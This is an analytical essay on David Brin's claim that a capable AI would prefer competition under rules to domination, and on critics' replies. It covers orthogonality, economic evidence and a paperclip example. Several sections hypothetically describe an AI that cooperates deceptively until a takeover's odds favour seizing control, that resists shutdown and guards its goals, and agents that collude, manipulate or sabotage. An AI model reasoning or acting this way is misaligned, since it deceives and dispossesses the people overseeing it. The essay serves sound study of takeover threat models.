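# Would a sufficiently capable AI choose positive-sum competition over domination?

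## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an AI far more capable than any human, with goals that differ from ours, may take what it needs and leave people no say. Muehlhauser and Helm, two researchers on AI risk, warn that if such an AI improved itself until no one could stop it, the outcome could be disastrous for humans and for what they value. A smaller group of writers doubts that such an AI would want to take over. They expect it to notice that people produce much more through fair competition under rules, as in markets or science, than under control from the top, and to conclude that taking control would leave it worse off.

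David Brin, an American science fiction novelist with a doctorate in physics, makes the argument most explicitly of these writers. His boldest statement of it is a blog post of 31 January 2026, *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026). The post contrasts a pyramid-shaped society, in which a few people at the top command everyone below, with a diamond-shaped one, in which people compete on fairly level terms and hold one another to account. Brin grants that the diamond may be less stable, but he holds that it has brought more wealth, progress and success than all other systems of governance combined, and that this difference "cannot escape notice by smart beings."

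### The terms

An interaction is positive-sum if all parties together can gain from it. When a plumber buys a loaf from a baker, the plumber would rather have the bread and the baker would rather have the money, so both gain. An interaction is zero-sum if one party's gain is always another's loss, as when two friends split a restaurant bill and each pound one saves is an extra pound the other pays.

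Brin uses "competitive arena" to mean an institution in which rivals compete under common rules so that the result benefits others too. His five arenas are markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. Two cafés on the same street are a small example. Their competition for any single customer is zero-sum, but the rules forbid sabotage, such as breaking the other's windows. Each café can therefore win only by pleasing customers, who get better coffee as a result.

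Domination means securing one's goals by permanently removing others' power to refuse or resist. For example, a landowner who gains lasting control of the only well in a valley no longer has to offer the neighbours terms they like.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves another goal. Suppose a woman saves for train tickets so that she can see her sister. Seeing her sister is her final goal, and saving the money is instrumental. If her sister moves in next door, she stops saving. Agents drop instrumental goals when something else serves their final goals better, so an AI that cooperates with humans only as a means to its final goals could stop cooperating if it found a better means.

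Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many kinds of task, whatever the goals are. An AI is aligned with humans to the degree that its goals give weight to what is good for them, and misaligned to the degree that they do not. An estate agent is aligned with a buyer if he talks her out of a damp house because he would hate to see her stuck with it. A colleague who cares only about commission is misaligned with her, but he may give her the same advice because he wants her friends as clients.

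Humans could be safe with a capable AI for either of two reasons. Intelligence might bring benign values with it, or the AI's values might stay alien to ours and it might still find cooperation with humans the better way to get what it wants. These are separate possibilities, and much of the early argument over Brin's idea came from people who had different ones in mind.

### The argument from 2009 to 2026

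Brin first based his case on the problem of error and added the argument about wealth later. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, published an early version, *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, in August 2009. In it he starts from the premise that every mind is deluded about something, leaders above all, and that AIs will be too. Logic and sound habits of self-doubt might cut a mind's error rate in half, or even by a factor of a hundred, but he argues that no method a mind applies to itself will remove all its delusions. He thinks the remedy is criticism from others that no leader can escape, a process he calls reciprocal accountability, and he credits the Enlightenment with building institutions that supply it. He concludes that the safest future with AI would contain many powerful AIs that compete with each other under civil rules, and that the wisest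 of them would maintain this arrangement because they would know that they might be mistaken.

Of the things Brin offers an AI, help finding its mistakes has the widest appeal, because accurate beliefs help with nearly any goal. An AI would not have to like people to want this. Brin doesn't explain in the 2009 text why the critics have to be human or why they have to be free. His reason for giving AIs rights is practical. AIs that feel they have a stake in a civilisation may join in its habit of mutual correction.

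Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI risk, replied that Brin was being somewhat anthropomorphic, because inviting AIs to join a community does not ensure that they will care. Humans respond to such an invitation, he argued, because millions of years of evolution in social groups gave them complicated motives for doing so. He said no AI will have those motives unless someone studies them closely and programs them in.

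The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes emerging technologies, quoted both men on its blog and sided more with Brin. It accepted Anissimov's point as certainly true but doubted that it made much difference. The bet, it said, was that the advantages to AIs of belonging to civilisation are "so great that they will have no other rational choice," and nobody was relying on their gratitude. The institute also pointed to a precursor, *Mind Children*, a book that the roboticist Hans Moravec had published nearly twenty years earlier.

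That answer moves the dispute from the AI's values to its means, and the stronger version of the argument has kept that focus. But the answer overlooks the possibility that a very powerful AI could take civilisation over. For a human, the alternative to belonging to civilisation is something like a hut in the woods, which is much worse. A very powerful AI might be far better off inside civilisation than outside it and still do better as its owner than as a member. A choice is also rational only given some goal, and the Foresight post leaves open what the AI's goal would be.

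Readers on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, were harsher. One commenter in the thread *Friendlier AI through politics* objected to Brin's picture of great minds that contend "politely, and under civil rules". The commenter argued that somebody would first have to work out how to build AIs that reliably refrain from force against each other, so Brin had assumed a solution to much of the problem. Another did not see why AIs that correct each other's delusions would still care about humans. A third guessed, with evident disbelief, that humans were supposed to make themselves useful by pointing out the machines' irrationalities.

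A fuller exchange took place in autumn 2010. The LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010) is named after an AI researcher who had just published an attack on what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on AI risk. The idea was roughly that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably become superhuman quickly and then probably not keep humans around. One commenter went further than Goertzel, claiming that intelligence past a certain point requires empathy because a mind without it suffers consequences too severe to overcome.

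An opponent asked who would face the consequences, and how much empathy the commenter had for an *E. coli* bacterium. The commenter replied that the AI would face them, and that he or she had no empathy for a bacterium. But humans, unlike bacteria, can play positive-sum games, and an AI that destroyed them for a quick gain would pass up "positive-sum games of potentially infinite length and utility". The commenter did not think that humans could punish a sufficiently powerful AI, so the only consequence for the AI would be the loss of these opportunities.

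The opponent then asked why an AI should cooperate with something that can do nothing the AI cannot do itself. The commenter answered that cooperation may take fewer resources than doing the job alone. Others replied that this compares trading with humans only to ignoring them. They said an AI with advanced technology could also use the matter humans are made of to build something more efficient, or simulate humans using less energy than it takes to keep real ones alive. The commenter had also appealed to formal definitions of intelligence, and one reply noted that such definitions usually don't specify the agent's goals.

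The commenter defending cooperation lost ground here, partly by making concessions. If empathy is owed only to partners with something to trade, then an AI to which humans are like bacteria owes them none. The commenter also conceded that wiping out humanity for a short-term gain would be intelligent for an AI with a pressing enough need, unless its goal was to preserve humanity, and only doubted that a superintelligent AI would ever be in that situation. The appeal to endless games is also weaker than it seems. Any patient player gains more from an endless stream of gains than from a single finite one, but the AI loses that stream only if nobody else can replace humans as partners. If it can build better partners, it can take the single gain and keep the stream. Still, the exchange replaced a hope that AI would behave well with a claim about payoffs, which can be tested.

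Brin returned to the subject in a 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, and then in a self-published book, *AIlien Minds*, released in March 2026. The book's page repeats his earlier theme that the tools for a soft landing with AI already exist in the ways modern citizens deal with each other and raise their children.

### A prediction and a proposal

In these writings, Brin predicts that capable AIs will see the value of competitive arenas and may well choose them. He also proposes that people build arenas for AIs now, so that AIs police one another. He seldom separates the prediction from the proposal.

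The *WIRED* essay is mostly a proposal. Brin wants AIs to be distinct individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity, that earn rewards such as extra memory or processing power for exposing each other's misdeeds. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, a short statement for a survey of experts, Brin (2026) writes that the reciprocal competition among lawyers, businesses and scientists "could be applied to synthetic beings". In an older essay, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he adds that this needs diverse designs and minds in a generally open environment.

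The proposal could work even if the prediction fails. AIs with no appreciation of the Enlightenment might behave well because evenly matched rivals were watching them and they stood to lose something by misbehaving. The prediction could also come true if nobody had built any arenas for AIs. But Brin's proposal relies on the prediction at one point. When he asks why such clever beings would go on cooperating, he mentions citizenship and the right incentives, then hopes they will see an accountable system as "in their own best interest". Somebody has to enforce the rewards and registration, and once AIs are too fast for human institutions to follow, the enforcers have to be other AIs that want the system to last. Brin ends the essay by admitting "I don't know that it will work", though he thinks nothing else can.

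He also does not expect AIs to behave well in every kind of competition. On the day the book appeared, Brin (2026), in *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re*, described a Stanford and Harvard study called *Agents of Chaos*. On his account, autonomous AI agents in competitive environments drifted toward manipulation, collusion and sabotage when their rewards favoured winning. He saw this as evolution at work, but added that "competition can be tamed!" by rules like those the Enlightenment found. His hopes therefore depend on the rules and on who is able and willing to uphold them.

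Brin states the prediction most fully in the January 2026 post, where he gives an AI three reasons to prefer the diamond. The first is output, as described above. The second is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a universe with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. Brin thinks powerful AIs will infer that most civilisations slid into rigid hierarchy and stagnated, and will conclude that they should try something less easy. The third is that open competition produced the AIs themselves.

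The Fermi argument is the weakest of these. Stagnation is only one of many possible explanations for why we see no signs of alien civilizations, and the argument would sway an AI only if it accepted that explanation and also minded stagnation. An AI whose final goal was to preserve a fixed state of affairs might be satisfied with a rigid, uninventive world.

Brin hedges more than his most quotable line suggests. He is sure that AIs will grasp the difference in results, but he says only that they might find the courage or ability to use Enlightenment methods. He names Washington, Franklin, Pericles and Franklin Roosevelt as leaders who chose flatter systems, but says that nearly all ruling classes have found reasons to prefer hierarchy and that ruling AIs might do the same. He allows that their reasons might be right. He remarks that keeping a diversity of AIs who can check one another is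 an inconvenience "if you are already one of the monoliths". The unqualified claim that a rational AI has no alternative comes from the Foresight post.

### Five premises

The prediction needs more steps than Brin spells out. In its strong form, on which a sufficiently capable AI would choose positive-sum competition with humans over domination, it rests on five premises:

1. Competitive arenas outperform domination.
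2. A sufficiently capable AI would recognise this.
3. The AI's goals would make it want what arenas produce.
4. Taking part in arenas would serve those goals better than dominating.
5. Humans would keep a place in the arenas.

Premise 2, that a capable AI would recognise that arenas outperform domination, is the least disputed. The historical record that impresses Brin is in books and on web pages, and he remarks that he is making his argument to the AIs that will one day scan his post. Anissimov denied that an AI would care about the reasoning, but never that it could follow it. However, premise 2 depends on premise 1. If arenas do not outperform domination, or do so only for creatures like us, a capable AI would presumably recognise that instead.

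The main disagreement is over the other four premises. Premise 1 generalises from human history, mostly the last two centuries, to a kind of agent that does not appear in that history. Human rulers are slow, badly informed and surrounded by flatterers, and it is an open question how much of the failure of hierarchy comes from those defects. A commenter on Brin's blog also pointed out that nearly all the firms competing in open markets are hierarchies inside, so the contrast between the pyramid and the diamond is not clean.

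Anissimov attacked premise 3, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has since generalized the attack in his orthogonality thesis, which claims that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The premise could still hold in two ways. An AI might value discovery, wealth and the correction of error for their own sake, or it might want them because they help with something else. The second possibility assumes much less about the AI's values, but it means the AI would cooperate only as long as cooperation served its other goals.

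There is a gap between premises 1 and 4. Premise 1 is about how much everyone produces in total, and premise 4 is about how much the AI gets of what it wants. Suppose arenas yield 100 units of something the AI values, and its share is 30. If domination cut the total to 50 but let the AI keep all of it, the AI would do better by dominating, even though arenas are twice as productive. In general, suppose arenas yield a total of A, of which the AI receives a share s, and domination yields D, all of which the AI keeps. The AI then gains from taking part only when s × A is greater than D. If arenas are twice as productive, its share has to be more than half. Brin himself gives an example when he complains that oligarchs keep trying to subvert markets and democracy. They have lived amid the benefits of open competition, and some of them still try to take control because they keep what they gain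 from cheating, while most of the loss falls on others.

Premise 4 also has to deal with arrangements that combine competition with command. An AI might run competitions beneath it and keep final authority for itself. Brin sees something like this in the Chinese Communist Party, a narrow group at the top that oversees more competitive systems below. He thinks it is failing in many ways because it isn't open enough, but he says the outcome is still undecided. His own preferred future has room for a light-handed "overmind" that supervises and regulates, since competitive systems break down when nobody maintains the rules. An AI in that position would enforce the rules while also competing, and could collect much of what competition produces without giving up the power to end it.

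Premise 5 can fail even if the first four hold. AIs might build excellent markets, courts and sciences for one another and have no use for us in any of them. The LessWrong commenter who could not find the step from mutual correction among AIs to concern for humans noticed this gap in the 2009 version of the argument, and it remains in 2026. Brin wants natural and cyborg humans in the system "to whatever extent we are capable", but that extent might be small, and might shrink, alongside minds that think much faster than ours and can copy themselves.

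## Do open competitive arenas outperform control from the top, and would they for an AI?

Brin bases his prediction on the premise that competitive arenas outperform domination. There are good reasons to believe something like this about human societies, although the advantage economists have measured is much smaller than the one Brin describes. But some of those reasons depend on the limits of human minds, which an AI may not share.

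### Why competition under rules works

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge needed to plan an economy is local and short-lived, and never reaches a central planner. A shipper knows which steamers will leave half empty, and a factory manager knows that a machine is idle. They can use this knowledge only if they make the decision themselves or willingly help whoever does. Sending it to a central office as statistics works badly, because the office has to lump together goods that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter to the decision.

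In a market, prices make it unnecessary to pass on most of this knowledge. In Hayek's example, a source of tin dries up. The price of tin rises, which gives everyone who uses it a reason to use less, though hardly any of them know what happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the users of those also use less. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone ordering them to.

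Competition also exposes mistakes. A chemist may be reluctant to look for the flaw in her own result, but a rival who wants the same prize has a reason to. This works only if the rival can't shut her laboratory instead. In a blog post on Hayek and markets, Brin writes that for most of the past 6,000 years an unregulated market meant rule by whoever already had the wealth.

The third advantage is invention. An inventor inside a hierarchy needs her superiors' approval, and one refusal may stop her idea. In a market she can take a rejected idea to another backer or start her own firm. She and her backers bear most of the loss if the idea fails, and others copy it if it succeeds.

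Open competitive arenas still need a central body. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that an election needs a trusted commission to collect the votes, and an auction needs an auctioneer to collect the bids. But the auctioneer applies a procedure fixed in advance and cannot choose to give the item to a friend.

### Does history favour arenas?

In *Nonzero*, the American journalist Robert Wright argues more broadly that evolution, first biological and then cultural, produces ever more complex organisms and societies, and that complexity favours relations in which all sides can gain. In his review of the book, *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, Francis Fukuyama describes how this works in human history. Societies grow by solving one problem of cooperation after another, such as how to hunt big game together and later how to trade, and conflict with other societies pushes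 them to solve the next one. Wright argues that this was probable, rather than luck, because some inventions arose more than once. Farming, for example, began separately in several parts of the world.

Even if Wright is right that positive-sum relations tend to spread, that doesn't mean competitive arenas do. One of his biological examples is mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and which biologists think descend from free-living bacteria that joined a host cell. Both partners gained, but mitochondria can no longer leave. Fukuyama makes a similar point about politics. Most games have several stable outcomes, he argues, and a dictatorship can supply public goods just as a democracy can. He adds that a planetary government, if one arises, may be a giant police state.

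Wright largely agrees about this danger. In *The God Test* (2026), he applies his long view to AI and expects a "global brain" made up increasingly of AIs as well as people. He thinks there is no realistic alternative that would protect human interests, but also that some global brains would be miserable to belong to. In *The God We Deserve*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that global coordination could mean a decentralised democracy, which he would prefer, or a totalitarian nightmare. He also described a study in which two language models, each told to maximise its revenue from selling widgets and allowed to talk to the other, settled into what amounted to price-fixing, a positive-sum arrangement for the models at the buyers' expense.

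So Wright supports Brin less than their shared vocabulary suggests. He even draws a different practical lesson, at least for nations. *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he thinks the only safe path is global coordination, not competition.

### What the growth data show

Brin's claim that open societies have outproduced all others combined is hard to test, because those societies also differ from the rest in geography, law and when they industrialised. Economists have tested a narrower claim about one of his arenas, democracy.

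Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They classed each country in each year as a democracy or not, and estimated an equation of this form:

y(c,t) = β·D(c,t) + γ₁·y(c,t−1) + … + γ₄·y(c,t−4) + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of income per person in country c and year t, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as climate, and the year effect removes worldwide booms and slumps. The equation includes income from the four previous years because countries often become democratic after an economic slump, and an ordinary recovery could otherwise look like a benefit of democracy.

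The estimate of β was about 0.8 per cent. This small gain accumulates because income in one year carries over strongly to the next. The long-run effect is β divided by one minus the sum of the γs. That sum was about 0.96, which gives 0.8 ÷ 0.04, or roughly 20 per cent more income per person, most of it within 25 years. Using waves of democratisation among a country's neighbours to predict its own democratisation gave a similar result.

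Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin (2016), in *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, challenged an earlier version of this finding. They asked 165 country experts why each transition to democracy had happened, and separated the transitions caused by economic turmoil from those with other causes. Growth did not rise after the transitions with other causes. They concluded that the apparent benefit came from countries that had democratised because of a crisis and then recovered.

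This is a serious objection, because a country's recent income doesn't reveal why its old regime fell. But sorting the transitions by cause leaves fewer to study, and knowing how a country fared afterwards may influence how experts remember the causes. A positive effect still seems more likely than not, but its size is quite uncertain.

Even at face value, 20 per cent over 25 years is about 0.7 per cent a year. That is a worthwhile gain, but far less than Brin's "more than everything else combined". The size of the gain also affects an AI's choice between taking part and dominating. If arenas yielded 120 and domination 100, an AI that kept everything under domination would need more than 83 per cent of the arenas' output to gain from taking part. The comparison is not quite fair to Brin, since many of the autocracies in the data also had markets and science, and an economy run entirely by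 command would presumably do worse.

### Where hierarchy wins

If markets are so good at using knowledge, we need to explain why firms don't run on them internally. A worker usually moves from one department to another because a manager told him to, not because the other department offered a higher price. Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) explains that using a market is costly because people have to find out the prices, haggle, and write a contract for each exchange. A firm saves those costs by giving orders. But as it grows, its managers make more mistakes and lose track of more detail, so it stops growing at about the point where organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market.

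On Coase's account, neither markets nor hierarchies are better in general, and the boundary between them moves with technology. He thought the telephone and better management methods would tend to make firms larger, but noted that most inventions also lower the cost of using markets. The net effect depends on whether that cost falls further than the cost of organising work inside a firm. AI could lower both, since it might negotiate many contracts very quickly, which favours markets, or keep track of many departments, which favours command.

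Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect powerful AI to favour control from the top, because it can turn workers' unrecorded know-how into something a firm can record and own, and it lets the people in charge process far more information. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, describes their model as one in which headquarters no longer has to leave decisions to local "entrepreneurs" once it has access to their knowledge. The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find the early evidence largely consistent with this, though they also discuss conditions that could favour decentralisation.

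Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the relevant information could conceivably reach the result that prices bring about. He added that even such a mind would have to give each scarce resource a number showing how much it mattered. It would therefore use something like prices in its own calculations, but it would not need separate owners. Hayek's case against central planning rests on the claim that no single mind will ever have all that information.

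A recent simulation shows how much depends on that claim. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner's welfare loss averaged 0.10 in the first ten economies, compared with 0.27 for the better market. But the planner could use the full table of which industries supply which, knowledge that Hayek thought real planners could never collect. The firms could not use that table, and in one representative economy about 41 per cent of the sectors had no firm in them. Fernández Salguero says that the result does not show planning to be superior.

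*Would AI-enabled communism work?*, an op-ed in the *Khaleej Times*, takes Hayek to imply that not even an all-powerful language model could collect all the knowledge a planner needs, since some of it never gets into statistics. That seems right for a system that only reads reports, but an AI that can copy itself could put a copy in the factory. The copy could see an idle machine, decide on the spot what to do with it, and tell the other copies whatever they need to know. Hayek's remedy was to leave the decision to the person who knows the circumstances, and here the planner fills that role itself. Human organisations can't do this because each person has limited time and people differ in what they know, as *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) assumes in its model of firms.

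The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people add to general knowledge as a by-product of learning about their own problems. In the model, AI agents weaken people's reason to learn, and in the worst case the stock of useful general knowledge gradually disappears. An AI that centralised everything might therefore lose a source of knowledge it relied on, which would give it a reason to keep people learning until it could do the learning itself.

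### Copies that compete with each other

An AI that accepted the whole case for competition might hold the competition among its own copies, and get the discoveries and criticism without admitting any outsider or giving up any power. Brin's answer is that AIs will easily understand how to split into independent units, because they can do it whenever they wish, but may find it hard to keep the units separate enough to "truly and sincerely compete".

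He does not say why it would be hard. One plausible reason is that copies share blind spots. Suppose three reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are independent, one error in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the reviewers are identical, they miss the same errors, and one in ten gets through, as with a single reviewer.

The board game Go provides evidence for both sides. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, purely by having it play against itself. It then won all 100 games against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Evidently, self-play can produce enormous gains without an outside opponent. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, later trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, another program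 that had learned by self-play to play better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games, although it was not good at Go in general. It exploited a serious weakness that self-play had left in KataGo, leading it into blunders that strong human players could learn to provoke as well.

This supports Brin's argument only partly. The critic that found KataGo's weakness was another program, which people had trained for the purpose. KataGo had lacked an opponent that differed from it in the right way, and the result doesn't show that such an opponent must be human or free. A capable AI could presumably build varied critics for itself, with different designs and training. Go is also an easy case because its rules settle who won. In politics or basic science, it may take decades to discover which side was wrong.

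The other difficulty is that critics may have a motive to flatter whoever controls them. A king can set his ministers to debate, but if he can dismiss them, they may tell him what he wants to hear. Copies that share the AI's final goal and don't mind deletion have no such reason to flatter it. But if the AI trains them differently to remove the blind spots they share, they may end up with somewhat different goals, which they would have reason to hide from an AI that can edit or delete them. It may then no longer get honest criticism unless it gives up that power, which would make them its rivals.

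So Brin's objection is best read as a claim that the more the units differ, the more errors they catch and the less the AI can trust them. We don't know how steep this trade-off is. It might be easy to build minds that reason very differently but want exactly the same thing, in which case the objection fails. Even if it succeeds, it only shows that an AI would benefit from independent critics. Those critics could be other AIs, though rival AIs might not stay honest with one another.

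### The silent sky

Brin thinks the Fermi paradox could be the deciding factor for AIs. He reads it as a warning that rigid hierarchies stagnate. His reading assumes that many civilisations have arisen, and that societies everywhere easily become rigid hierarchies and rarely stop being them.

We do not know that many civilisations have arisen. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, estimated how many there should be using the full range of scientific uncertainty about each step, such as how often life begins, instead of the usual single best guesses. They found a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. If there is none, an AI can learn nothing from the silence about how civilisations govern themselves.

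If there have been many other civilizations, stagnation can explain the silence only if it kept nearly all of them at home. But an empire that had stopped having new ideas could still spread for millions of years if its spacecraft worked, and a few such empires would leave signs across the sky. Brin also thinks open, diamond-shaped societies are far more creative than pyramids, so any that lasted should be easier to see. Their absence might mean that open societies always turn into pyramids, as he fears, but it fits just as well with open societies destroying themselves, perhaps because they let too many people develop dangerous technologies. An AI that believed the second explanation would have a reason to tighten its control.

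How much stagnation matters to an AI also depends on its goals. An AI that wanted to use as much of the universe as possible would care a great deal about a trap that keeps civilisations on their home planets. But it might decide that it could avoid the trap with better spacecraft and more varied critics, without free humans.

### How far the premise holds

A moderate version of premise 1 is well supported for human societies. Competition under enforced rules generally works better than command across a whole society, though the competing firms use a great deal of command internally. Democracy probably helps too, but economists still dispute how much.

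Hierarchies in human history have usually suffered for their failures because outsiders did better, which is another pattern that may not carry over to an AI. A stagnant kingdom loses trade, talent and wars to more productive neighbours, and Wright's account of history relies on this pressure. An AI that had removed every rival wouldn't face it. The AI might produce less than it would have in an open world, but no competitor could take advantage of that.

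Nobody has yet measured how open competitive arenas would compare with an AI that had copies of itself in every workshop and varied critics under its own control. That arrangement could lose a great deal or almost nothing by having no one in it who was free to refuse. The history of human kings and planners, from medieval courts to Soviet ministries, is a poor guide to how much it would lose.

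## Does knowing that cooperation pays give an AI a reason to cooperate?

If open competition under rules produces more than control from the top, even for an AI, a capable AI would presumably work this out. Critics of Brin reply that we still couldn't infer anything about what the AI would do, because his argument presumes that the AI is already partly aligned with us. An AI with other goals could accept his whole account of history and still take over. This is an objection to premise 3, that the AI's goals would make it want what arenas produce. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the argument is understood.

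### Intelligence and final goals

The objection usually rests on the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. On this view, an AI could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. People often use the word more broadly, to include good sense about what is worth wanting. To separate the two, Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner who might, for instance, move all his dental appointments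 to Tuesdays.

The thesis is also supported by David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that a belief moves someone to act only together with a desire. When two neighbours hear the same forecast of rain, the forecast alone gives neither of them a reason to do anything. One wants dry washing and so brings it indoors, while the other wants his beans watered and so puts the hose away.

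Some philosophers think, contrary to Hume, that certain beliefs, perhaps moral ones, can motivate people by themselves. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still hold if they are right, since an AI might have other desires strong enough to override such beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. The belief that markets produce more than central planning is unlikely to motivate by itself, because it is only about output.

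Armstrong (2012), in *General purpose intelligence*, defends a slightly narrower thesis. He leaves out goals too complicated for an agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wanted to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long. For all other goals, he argues that denying the thesis has implausible consequences. If no highly intelligent AI could have the goal of making paperclips, for example, then a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient AI with that goal would fail even with a million years and huge resources. Neither training by rewards nor any course of evolution could produce such an AI. Armstrong thinks these are extraordinarily strong claims, and that we should accept the thesis until somebody finds such a goal and explains why it is impossible.

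A critic might reply that such AIs could exist in theory, but that every superintelligent AI humans actually built would end up with one of a few goals. Armstrong answers that the builders would have their own goals and would try to keep the AI from drifting away from those goals. The critic is right only if nearly all builders would fail, even if they saw the drift coming.

Armstrong also describes an "Oracle", a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. A human-level AI with the goal of making paperclips could list its possible actions, ask the Oracle how many paperclips each would lead to, and pick the best. Together, the two would behave like a superintelligent AI with that goal. Anyone who thinks such an AI is impossible must therefore think the Oracle is impossible too. But any superintelligent AI has to be able to predict the results of its own actions,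 and it is hard to see why that skill should work only for some goals. This is his most convincing argument because it does not depend on how well people can control what they build.

The thesis is about which AIs are possible, not which are likely. Armstrong expects the likely range to narrow as people learn how advanced AIs will be built. He thinks that by the time the first one is nearly ready, it will probably have either the goals its designers chose or some specific goals they gave it by mistake. So the thesis gives no reason to expect an AI to want something bizarre. But anyone who expects a particular AI to care about an open society needs evidence about its goals, and its intelligence is not such evidence.

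The orthogonality thesis could be wrong in a way that doesn't support Brin's argument. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano gives some significant probability to the idea that only certain goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. Intelligence and goals would then be connected, but in a way that was bad for us.

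### Three ways to recognise the value of arenas

When Brin predicts that AIs will recognise the value of competitive arenas, he could mean any of three things:

- On the factual reading, the AI learns that arenas produce more than domination.
- On the final-goal reading, the AI comes to want creativity, diversity or progress for their own sake.
- On the instrumental reading, the AI sees that arenas would give it more of whatever it already wants.

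Brin's January 2026 post contains all three. He predicts that AI will learn a fact when he writes that it "will grasp the notion of positive sum systems". He also warns that AIs that choose to dominate will have to live with the "galling fact" that crude human beings took on a challenge the AIs were afraid to face. Only an AI that cared about courage or achievement would find this galling, so the warning relies on the final-goal reading. Finally, he praises arenas for finding errors and raising output, which an AI could use for many different ends.

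An aside in the same post shows the difference between these readings. Brin complains that Wall Street programs its high-frequency trading software to be "predatory, amoral, secretive and insatiable". These programs compete in markets all day, but nobody supposes that they value markets. They trade because their builders designed them to make money. Better data improves their trading without giving them any other goal.

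### A paperclip maximiser that knows all of economics

A common example in this debate is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose this AI knows more economics than any economist and agrees with Brin about the last two centuries. It expects to make 10 trillion paperclips if it stays in an open economy, selling its services and buying steel. If it seized the world's factories, the world would produce less in total, but the AI could use most of the output for paperclips and would make 40 trillion.

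On the factual reading, the AI knows that open markets produce more in total, and this knowledge makes its forecasts more accurate. It could explain to a finance minister why price controls cause shortages. But its goal is to make paperclips, not to increase total output, and economics does not imply that it should have a different goal.

On the final-goal reading, the AI wants a creative and diverse civilisation for its own sake, as well as paperclips. It would then give up some paperclips to keep one. But if it were sure that a takeover would succeed, it would hold back only if it valued the open civilisation at more than 30 trillion paperclips, because that is how many it would be giving up. A mild liking for human creativity would not be enough. This AI also has a goal that the original one lacked. Somebody had to give it that goal, or something had to change what it wanted, and learning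 economics does neither. (Whether greater intelligence could do it is a separate question.)

On the instrumental reading, the AI still wants nothing but paperclips, but it has to consider that a takeover might fail. Suppose a takeover had a 10 per cent chance of success, and that if it failed, people would shut the AI down and it would make no paperclips. It would then expect 4 trillion paperclips on average from trying, compared with 10 trillion from trade, so it would trade. It would keep its contracts, pay its suppliers and perhaps even fund research on steel. People who dealt with it would find it hard to distinguish from an AI that loved open societies. Arbital similarly argues that a paperclip maximiser can do science or pretend to be nice "for now" just as well as an AI that values those things for themselves.

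Once its chance of success rose above 25 per cent, however, the AI would do better on average by attempting a takeover. At 50 per cent, it would expect 20 trillion paperclips from the attempt, twice what it would get from trade. Its goal and its knowledge of economics would be the same as before.

The critics are therefore right about the final-goal reading, which assumes part of what Brin needs to show. The factual reading fails for Hume's reason, because it supplies a belief without a desire. But the orthogonality thesis is no objection to the instrumental reading, which doesn't require the AI's goals to be good. The AI already wants something, such as paperclips, and needs only a belief about how to get it. An AI with a bizarre goal can be an excellent judge of means, and the more intelligent it is, the less likely it is to overlook a beneficial trade. Whether trade would serve its goal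 better than domination depends on a comparison of payoffs, which is the subject of premise 4.

### Why very different goals lead to similar means

Premise 3 is more plausible than the critics suggest if we read it instrumentally, because of Bostrom's own instrumental convergence thesis. This holds that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents would seek them. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to avoid being switched off, because then it would make no more paperclips. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because a future version that wanted stamps would make stamps instead. However, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality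 Thesis*, argue that an AI might change its goals to become better at cooperating and bargaining.

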